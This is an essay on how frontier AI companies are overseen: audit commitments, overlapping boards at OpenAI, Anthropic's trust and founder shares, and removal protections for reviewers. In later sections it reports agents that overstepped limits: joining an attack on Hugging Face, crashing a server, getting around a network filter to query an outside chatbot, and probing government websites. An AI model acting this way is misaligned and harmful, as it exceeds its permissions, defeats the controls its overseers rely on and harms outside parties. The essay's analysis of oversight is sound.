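Most criticism of the Accord concerns its outside auditors. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the companies promised independent assessments without agreeing on auditors' qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods or publication. The Accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the Accord with a June order that set up voluntary government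 scrutiny of frontier models before release.

The *National Law Review* piece accepts that a company may still get an honest report from an evaluator it hires and pays, if other safeguards protect the evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that assesses controls it helped design. Another firm might agree to test so little that it misses the main danger, and customers could mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. She would require assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and accept outside review. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so she would probably gain from a formal standard, but both failures she describes are easy to imagine.

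Financial auditing has a more settled standard. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the board's audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. An audit firm may not keep a client's accounts or run the client's internal audit, and the partner in charge must change every five years. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or finance chief, the firm must generally wait a year before auditing that company again. These rules separate functions and individuals as well as institutions, because Congress did not trust institutional separation alone to keep auditors independent.

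The law requires much less of AI companies. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of large developers from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The state's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire an auditor. The European Code calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

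Some of the Accord's signatories have since begun to appoint outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), also by Anthropic, says each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture is large enough that this may not make it dependent on Anthropic, but there is no agreed threshold for dependence. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding such work.

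OpenAI named four outside assessors in November and said their work supported its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi found this plausible but thought the programme fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised separately.

Anthropic's board also has a committee for safety and risk. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive. But the company is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. Anthropic has therefore separated executives more strictly from its safety committee than from its nominations committee.

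On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set dates for the remaining steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. An auditor might therefore start work a month before the company has decided what its controls should achieve.

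The companies may also write the standards for auditors. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies had already been planning their own standards body, without government oversight. These companies know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, so a body without them might write bad rules. But if they control the body, an auditor who thinks a test is too easy may have to approve a company that passes it, because the company helped decide what counts as a pass.

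## When the same people hold both posts

Suppose the AI company with the limit of 5 break-ins puts its head of review in charge of release as well. She has to decide whether the hinted cases count, and she also has to launch before a rival does.

People who trust institutions expect the review to do some good even though the same person holds both posts. She has to write down her reasons, the testers have the logs, and the review department's staff want to protect its reputation. Vile expected some check of this kind, and Waldron's judges in Northern Ireland seem to have kept two jobs apart in their own minds. People who demand separate personnel expect much less. Madison relied on ambition to make officials defend one office against another, but she has ambitions in both. They expect her to follow every procedure and still clear the launch.

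This is partly a factual disagreement about whether a reviewer who also runs the launch would hold back as many models as one who doesn't, given the same test results. The answer matters most when the company has a lot to lose by holding a model back, since both sides would expect even a reviewer who runs the launch to stop one that nobody cared about.

### Two rules from company law

German public companies have two boards. The management board runs the business, while the supervisory board oversees the managers, represents the company in dealings with them and may inspect the company's books. German law forbids anyone to sit on both boards at once. People with full authority to sign for the company are also barred from the supervisory board, so a chief executive can't be supervised by a deputy who holds that authority.

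The law separates the work as well as the people. The supervisory board may not manage the company, but certain kinds of transaction can require its consent. If it refuses, the managers can ask the shareholders to overrule it, which requires a three-quarters majority.

The ban has one exception. If the management board loses a member, or a member cannot serve, the supervisory board can appoint one of its own members to fill in for up to a year. The substitute may not act as a supervisor during that time, so he never approves his own decisions as he makes them. But after he returns to the supervisory board, he may end up reviewing the results of a year in which he was a manager.

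British companies usually have a single board, where executives sit alongside outside directors, so a ban like Germany's would not fit. The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) concentrates on the two most powerful posts. It says that one person should not be both chair and chief executive, and that a chief executive should not later become chair of the same company. If a former chief executive led the board, the new one might find it awkward to abandon a failing project that their predecessor had started.

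Neither piece of advice is binding. A listed company can depart from the Code if it explains why, and a board that wants its chief executive to become chair should consult the major shareholders first and publish its reasons. The Code's other provisions would still provide some checks in a company that combined the posts. One of the independent directors should be available to shareholders as an alternative contact, and should lead the other outside directors in appraising the chair each year without the chair present. The chair should not sit on the audit committee. Someone who trusts institutions could argue that these arrangements provide much of what a separate chair would.

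### Do companies suffer when one person holds both?

Researchers call it "CEO duality" when one person is both chair and chief executive, and for decades they have mostly studied whether companies with this arrangement perform worse. The usual reason to expect so is that managers spend other people's money, and a chief executive who leads the board has nobody above her to object. But such companies might also perform better if, as Hamilton argued about government, a single leader can act faster and is easier to blame.

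The results conflict. Yu reviewed 314 empirical studies in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance* and attributed their disagreement to differences in how researchers measured performance, designed their studies, chose samples and dealt with cause and effect. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies statistically, have not shown either arrangement to be clearly better. Those covering developed Western economies, including one by Dan Dalton and colleagues in 1998, found little evidence that independent boards or the choice between one leader and two improved company performance. Peng, Mutlu and van Essen (2025) draw on 84 studies in their chapter *Meta-analysis on board independence and CEO duality*. They report that earlier research in China had also generally failed to support the advice against duality, but China's policymakers went ahead with reforms.

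In *CEO Duality and Firm Performance Revisited*, Mohammadi, Basir and Lööf (2015) used data from 2005 to 2009 on more than 11,000 Swedish firms and found that firms with duality performed better. The link varied with how plentiful resources were in a firm's industry, how quickly conditions changed and how complex they were. It was also stronger among firms that were already performing well.

A Swedish sample of that size probably contains many small firms, some run by their owners. An owner who is both chair and chief executive is mostly risking her own money, so the problem a separate chair is meant to solve hardly arises. The result may therefore have little bearing on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

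The larger difficulty is that companies choose their own structure, and their choice may depend on how well they are doing. Suppose 200 companies all start with separate posts. By luck, 100 of them earn a return of 10 per cent and the other 100 earn 4 per cent. Boards like to reward success, so 40 of the lucky companies also make their chief executive the chair, while only 10 of the unlucky ones do. The 50 companies with combined posts now earn 8.8 per cent on average, and the 150 with separate posts earn 6.4 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would see an advantage in combining the posts, although doing so had no effect on returns.

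The bias can also make duality look harmful, because a struggling company may put one person in charge of everything to get through a crisis. Comparing each company with itself before and after a change only partly solves the problem, since whatever led the board to change its structure may also have changed its profits. Mohammadi and colleagues' finding about the best performers could mean that strong firms gain most from a single leader, or that chief executives get the second post because their firms are doing well.

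These studies are evidence against the claim that combining the posts reliably damages a company. They are much less useful for deciding whether a check survives when the posts are combined. A chair who stops one disastrous decision in twenty years may be worth having, but a five-year average of profits would probably not show the benefit. Profits also leave out most harm to outsiders, such as the patients of a hacked hospital.

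### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business it controls, OpenAI Group. The Group is a public benefit corporation, so it must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them. When this structure began in October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives "to avoid fragmented governance" as one reason for the overlap.

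That reason would be enough for most parent companies, which want their subsidiaries to follow instructions. But the Foundation is also responsible for stopping the Group from releasing something dangerous, and seven of the eight people who would have to stop it had already helped run the Group.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the restructuring before it went ahead. They accepted most of the overlap but barred it for one post. Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair may not be a director of the Group, though he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get. The committee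 can demand precautions or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, a contract between the Foundation and the Group will also give the committee an effective right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security.

For directors who sit on both boards, the attorneys general relied on legal duties. On safety and security matters, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. California also required directors who hold both seats to take yearly training on their duties to each board. The Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

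A director of both bodies therefore has the same duty in each meeting, at least on safety. But he has to recognise which questions concern safety. Suppose the testers want three more weeks with a model that the sales staff have promised to a bank. The director must ignore the bank's money if he treats the delay as a matter of safety, but can take it into account if he treats the delay as scheduling. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, complains that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it separates safety questions from others.

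### Whether OpenAI met the deadline

Both attorneys general wanted a second director who served only the Foundation, and gave OpenAI a year to provide one. Before it did, the overlap between the two boards grew. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, the founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, would join both boards. Each is both chairman and chief executive of his company, a combination that the British Code advises against.

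On 9 September OpenAI named Paul Christiano, who led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said he would join both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation's own announcement lists him as a director of the Foundation and only a non-voting observer at the Group. He also joined the safety committee. The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that is harshly critical of OpenAI on nearly everything else, accepts that it met the requirement.

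Delaware required at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the Group's board, and OpenAI clearly has them. California required "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only there. If "current" means as of October 2025, a newcomer doesn't qualify. That reading fits OpenAI's own statement that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. If "current" instead means anyone who is a director when the year ends, Christiano qualifies. The second reading seems more sensible, since California presumably cared more about having an independent director than about which one it was, but the first would have been more useful to anyone studying the question.

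The appointments barely changed the share of Foundation directors who sit on both boards, which was seven of eight at the start and is nine of eleven now. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority and everyone votes, Kolter and Christiano need to persuade four of the other nine. The committee gives them influence beyond their two votes. But at least one person on both boards, the retired general Paul Nakasone, is also on the committee, according to Inside Philanthropy.

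Christiano, by contrast, is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US government that tests frontier models. The Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. This recusal is broad, like Lord Irvine's, and it has the same drawback. The government loses his help with the work he probably knows best.

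### Has the committee restrained anyone?

The best available evidence is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, finds it encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used these powers.

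If the account is right, the committee has done more than approve whatever it received. That counts against the strongest version of the demand for separate personnel, in which any overlap makes a check worthless. It doesn't show that overlap is harmless, because the committee's leader was the only director without a seat on the Group's board. The delays may also have happened before October 2025, when the Group's board did not yet exist. If nobody resisted a delay, it may have required little sacrifice from the company. A week's wait for more data is weaker evidence of an effective check than a refusal to release a finished model that customers had already paid for.

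Critics point to July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 27 June, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later.

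The failure is at least as consistent with a shortage of staff and information as with a conflict of loyalties created by the overlapping boards. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of these events. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the Group. A committee of complete outsiders would have done no better if nobody had told it what was happening.

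Separate boards would not remove every conflict either. *OpenAI Report Card* says that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which won a 20-billion-dollar contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is one of OpenAI's business partners. Each man would have the same outside interest if he sat on only one board. The Foundation also has a financial interest, because it received 26 per cent of the Group, a stake then worth about 130 billion dollars. Even a director who serves only the Foundation helps oversee a stake that gains value when the Group's products sell.

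### The scientist who approves the release

At Anthropic, one person has held both posts. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure the company follows the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic gave this post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer.

Under the version of the policy published that month, Kaplan and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. The officer also decided what unclear parts of the policy meant, proposed policy changes to the board, and received reports from staff who thought the company had broken the rules. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the officer's exact authority may have changed.

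In the imaginary company, this would put the head of research in charge of much of the review department and part of the policy department. A good argument for this is that few people understand a new model as well as the scientists responsible for it. An officer who understood it less well might accept a misleading test because he didn't see what was wrong with it. A senior founder is also harder to ignore than a compliance manager. But a chief science officer has reasons to want his company's research to succeed, and he may have to hold back a model he helped to plan. The European Code's suggested allocation would give the monitoring to somebody else.

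The most obvious conflict was that the officer would judge complaints about himself. The policy dealt with this separately by letting staff report his conduct to the board instead. Like recusal, this works when somebody notices misconduct and complains, but not when the officer honestly reads an unclear rule in the way that suits his research. Requiring the chief executive's agreement helps only a little there, because the chief executive is likely to want the release at least as much as the officer does.

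### What would settle it

Records of individual votes would be more useful than a count of delays. For each major release, OpenAI could disclose, perhaps two years later, what the tests found, what a delay would have cost, and how each member of the committee voted. If members who sit on both boards had voted for expensive delays about as often as Kolter and Christiano, the case for separate personnel would look much weaker.

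A difference between the two groups would be harder to interpret, because Kolter and Christiano are both AI safety researchers and would probably be cautious in any seat. Following one person through a change of role would be a better test. If a committee member left the Group's board and then began to vote for delays he used to oppose, the second post would be a likely cause of his earlier opposition. OpenAI originally planned to move an existing director, which would have allowed this comparison if that director was on the committee, but it appointed a newcomer instead.

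A company could run an experiment instead of waiting for such an accident. It could take 20 old release decisions, remove the names, and give the files to 60 experienced reviewers. A third of them would only review. Another third would learn that they were also in charge of the launch and would receive a bonus if it went ahead on time. The rest would have the same two jobs and the same bonus, but would have to write out their reasons and defend them to the testers. A bonus puts less at stake than a career does, so the experiment would probably understate the pressure on a real executive.

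Suppose the reviewers with one job held back 12 of the 20 models on average, and those with two jobs and no procedures held back 7. If those with two jobs and procedures held back 11, the procedures would have achieved most of the effect of having a separate person. If they also held back 7, the procedures would only have led reviewers to write better excuses.

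## When the person checked can dismiss the checker

Even if the imaginary company gave its head of review no other job, he could still depend on the chief executive, who hired him, sets his bonus and can dismiss him without giving a reason. If he reports 7 break-ins against a limit of 5, she can replace him with somebody who thinks hinted cases don't count, and the new head of review will know why the old one was dismissed.

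Supporters of separate posts can answer that a chief executive has reason to avoid such a dismissal, because the board will probably ask why the head of review left a week before a launch. Sceptics reply that the chief executive rarely has to dismiss anybody, because the threat is enough. Counting dismissals won't show who is right, since a reviewer may keep his job because he always gives way or because the chief executive respects him.

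### Party and institution

Madison expected officials to defend their institution because their standing depended on it. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes (2006), in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, argued that political parties broke this link almost as soon as the American government began. A senator's career depends much more on her party than on the Senate's constitutional authority. If a president from her party fails, voters may punish her too, so she has little reason to fight him over the Senate's rights. A senator from the other party has a strong reason to fight him, but it comes from party competition and doesn't depend on the constitution's design.

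On this view, the United States has two systems of government under one constitution. When different parties hold Congress and the presidency, the branches check each other, sometimes to the point of deadlock. When one party holds both, much of the checking stops. Levinson and Pildes cited research finding that Congress gives executive agencies less discretion when the other party holds the presidency. They suggested protecting civil servants from party control and giving the minority party its own powers to investigate. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force a parliamentary inquiry.

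Mayhew's finding that Congress investigated presidents about equally often under either arrangement counts against them. But Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, who studied more than a century of investigations in *Investigating the President* (2016), found that the House of Representatives investigates much more when the other party holds the White House. The pattern was weaker in the Senate.

In 1937, Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add justices to the Supreme Court. His party held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but the Senate blocked the bill. The next year he campaigned against several Democrats who had opposed him, and nearly all of them won. He could not dismiss them because voters in their own states chose them. Party loyalty seems to weaken a check most when the party's leader also controls the members' careers.

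A company has no political parties, but shared stock or a shared boss can give its departments a common loyalty. A company also lacks an organised opposition that gains when the leadership fails. So Levinson and Pildes's argument probably applies more strongly to companies than to Congress, although they did not write about companies.

### Four ways to protect a checker

The law can make officials harder to control in several ways. A fixed term lets them stay until a set date. Protection against dismissal without cause means that a superior must prove something like neglect or misconduct to remove them, and can't dismiss them for reaching conclusions the superior dislikes. Outside appointment means that they are chosen by someone they won't be checking. Protected pay stops a superior from punishing them through their salaries. American federal judges have most of these protections. They serve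 during good behaviour, which in practice means for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and Congress may not cut their pay. The president chooses them, with the Senate's consent, but afterwards has no hold over them unless they want promotion.

Each protection has a gap that another can fill. If the head of review serves a three-year term and the chief executive decides whether to renew it, he may go easier on her in the third year. A single long term with no renewal would remove that temptation. If she can dismiss him only for cause but also judges whether cause exists, she can treat a late report as neglect of duty. He needs a court, an arbitrator or at least the board to hear his side. Protecting his salary does little good if she can move his staff to another department.

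Having several members with staggered terms also helps protect a committee. Suppose a review committee has five members with five-year terms, and one term ends each year. A chief executive who fills every vacancy needs three years to appoint a majority, provided nobody resigns. If all five terms end together, she can appoint a majority in one day.

These protections also keep incompetent people in office. A reviewer who misunderstands a test, or who blocks every release because nobody can blame him for a model the company never launched, will be as hard to remove as a brave one. This is the main reason to let the chief executive dismiss the reviewer, and it is a good reason if someone else can dismiss the chief executive.

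### Inspectors general

American inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside government departments. The president appoints those at the largest departments, with the Senate's consent, and may dismiss them without proving misconduct. But Congress relies on publicity and delay to protect them. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice of each dismissal and, since 2022, detailed reasons for it.

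On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general at once, without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. Eight of them sued. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, held that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to order the government to reinstate them. If she had, the president could have given that notice and dismissed them again when the 30 days were up.

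The inspectors had separate offices and staff and a statute that described their independence, but none of this protected them against the head of the organisation they inspected. The notice rule might still deter a president who worried about what Congress would do during the 30 days. But in January 2025 the president's party controlled both houses, the situation that concerned Levinson and Pildes.

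### Trump v. Slaughter

Members of the Federal Trade Commission had much stronger protection. By statute, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and the Supreme Court had upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in 2025 without claiming any of these grounds. She sued and won in the lower courts, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

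On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him". He argued that only this power makes them accountable to the president, and the president accountable to the people. Congress may create agencies to help it with its own functions, but it may not "foist those agencies upon the President", according to a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

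The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to end the same protection at other commissions that can sue in federal court, issue binding rules or decide claims. Roberts acknowledged that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that he did not mention bodies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints.

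The Federal Reserve is still protected for now. Trump had also tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, but in her case he claimed cause, alleging mortgage fraud, which she denies. A district court kept her in office while it considered the claim, and the Supreme Court left her there by five votes to four, as Texas Standard reported. Such protection therefore depends on judges who will examine the stated cause before the official loses the job.

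Roberts's reasoning resembles Hamilton's, and it again applies less well to a chief executive, because the people her product may harm do not elect her. The decision also binds only the government, so a private company can still promise its head of review that nobody will dismiss him without cause, and can still adopt Caputo's proposal to borrow features of the Federal Reserve.

But a promise not to dismiss the reviewer may be worth less in a company. If a company breaks an employment contract, a court will usually award the employee money, which a trillion-dollar company can afford, rather than give him his job back. To keep the reviewer in his post, the company would have to put the protection in a document that managers can't change, such as its certificate of incorporation or an agreement with an outside body.

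There is some evidence that formal protection alone is not enough. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks' legal independence with their countries' inflation. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where high turnover of bank governors was associated with higher inflation. Governments in trouble may both print money and replace governors, so this does not prove that dismissals caused the inflation. But it suggests that anyone judging a company's protections should find out how long its reviewers stay in their jobs.

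### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a stronger legal position than the people it oversaw. It controlled the business, could dismiss the chief executive, and owed investors no duty to increase profits. Neither investors nor staff could vote the directors out.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The four also removed Brockman as chairman of the board, and he resigned that day. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed 13 billion dollars, began pressing for Altman's return.

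Talks over the weekend failed, and on Sunday the board named an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days before, also signed. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley gave up their seats and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

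Nobody legally overruled the board. OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate, and in March 2024 published the firm's conclusion that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The directors could have refused every demand on the Monday, but they would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while Microsoft employed the people who knew how to build OpenAI's models.

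The employees had a financial reason to act as they did. Many held valuable equity, as TIME noted in 2024, and a planned sale of employee shares was in doubt. Many may also have thought the board was wrong, since it had given them only one vague sentence of explanation. The board's legal authority to dismiss the chief executive was not enough to win this fight, but a board that had published evidence of a dangerous model might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

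Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist*, in an article that TIME quotes, that self-regulation without outside oversight would be unenforceable, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". As two of the directors who lost, they had reason to blame the structure more than their own handling of it, but the structure did fail in roughly the way they describe.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

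That weekend, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't. Anthropic had designed a different body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to elect directors without managing the company.

The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. TIME reported that Anthropic's executives picked the first group. Since then the trustees have chosen new members themselves, for one-year terms, including, recently, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Such short terms would normally make officials anxious to please whoever renews them, but here the other trustees renew the terms, and the chief executive cannot pick a friendlier trustee. The drawback is that outsiders can't replace a complacent trustee, and a group that chooses its own members may keep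 the outlook of the executives who chose the first of them.

The trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors through a special class of stock, Class T. It had one of five board seats in early 2024, and its share of the seats grew as the company raised money. By the time Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the trust could fill four of seven seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

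A body entitled to elect most of a board's directors can lack a majority while one of its seats is vacant. In October, the pseudonymous *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors elected by the trust, three elected by stockholders, and one vacant trust seat. The company's certificate at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so his side would have won any ordinary vote that divided the two groups until the trust filled its seat.

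The trustees could dismiss the CEO only through the board. They could elect directors who wanted him to go and remove any who refused, but the directors would have to cast the votes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* makes the same distinction. Israel told TIME that even the trust's directors owe duties to stockholders, which was one reason he thought they could not do what OpenAI's board had done. That limit reassured investors, but it is a weakness from the public's point of view. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may put its mission ahead of profit, but Israel called this "a flexibility, not a mandate", and he knew of no way for the public to sue if it didn't.

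The trustees' position depends on who can change the rules. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and described a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so nobody outside could tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Israel answered a related worry by saying that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and could not force a change.

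After the prospectus, the question was how much power the founders, rather than the investors, have over the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders set up. The share gives them 50.1 per cent of general votes, which also count in electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. The filing also creates Class E stock, which gives other employees a vote on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

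If he is right about the votes, the filing gives legal power to an alliance similar to the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive and his staff could only threaten to leave, whereas founders and staff at Anthropic who opposed the trust could change its rules, and the trustees would know this before they started a fight.

But Amodei can't do it alone. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary Class A stockholders. Three of his six co-founders would have to side with him, and then the employees would have to agree. This is a real restraint, but it depends on colleagues who have worked together for years, most of whom probably want what he wants.

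The founders' power can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and ordinary stockholders would elect the rest. The trust may therefore matter most long after the period when the founders expect the greatest danger.

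### Founders who cannot be outvoted

Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, concentrate control further. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, owns only about an eighth of the company, but his special shares give him about three-fifths of the votes, so he can replace any director who tries to restrain him. Elon Musk also has dominant voting power at SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to divide power among seven people.

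Such control can protect a founder who wants to delay a model for safety tests, because impatient investors cannot replace him. Anthropic justifies its own arrangement partly in this way. But the same votes also protect a founder who ignores warnings. The Straits Times gives the example of activist shareholders who raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years. The company resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to resolve claims about the same subject, brought by people Zuckerberg could neither outvote nor dismiss.

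In a company like this, separating review from release can still prevent mistakes that the founder would want to prevent, but it can't do much when he is determined to go ahead. Seven founders are better than one in this respect if they are willing to vote against each other, but nobody outside Anthropic has been able to observe whether they are.

### Who paused OpenAI?

In August and September 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work several times. After the attack on Hugging Face, it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and soon after said it would pause all other training,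 evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved.

The Press Trust of India linked this wider pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

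These decisions were expensive, which makes them better evidence of caution than a week's delay for extra data, but they are weaker evidence of a check. The accounts describe decisions by "OpenAI", which could mean Altman, his safety staff, the board or Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee. No public account shows the committee using its authority to stop a release in these cases. If Altman wanted to release the model and the committee stopped him, the separation worked. If he read the test results and decided that a release would be dangerous or embarrassing, management made the choice, and a different chief executive could have chosen differently.

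The two are hard to tell apart, even for insiders. Managers may hold back a model because they expect the committee to reject it, in which case the committee has influenced the decision without acting. Public anger after the Hugging Face attack would also have given even a chief executive whom nobody could overrule a reason to be cautious.

OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. So the company that wanted to train the models would also judge whether it was safe to continue. With an outside check, the restart would have needed someone else's agreement.

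### Evaluators inside the building

In the same month, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, much like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The evaluators could see problems long before a finished report reached the public. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of why this could help. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An experienced outsider working alongside them might have asked about it sooner.

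An evaluator from another organisation also still has her own employer if she annoys the company, but that employer may lose the contract, the access or the money. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not depend on it financially deals with part of this problem. The rule does less about access, since an organisation that exists to study frontier models needs access from the companies that build them. A company could punish a critical report by letting an agreement expire.

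Rosenbacke and colleagues raise the more basic objection that outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They would accept a claim that someone has the power to stop a system only if the company named that person, gave the date the power took effect, published numbers that others could check, and had either used the stop or tested it under independent observation. Otherwise, they would prefer the company to admit that it had never stopped anything.

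*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a fairly standard account of accountability from political theory, which has three conditions. Someone must be able to see what an organisation does, make it explain itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. Embedded evaluators meet the first condition well. They can ask for explanations, though a manager may decline to give a good one. Nothing in the September promises lets them impose consequences.

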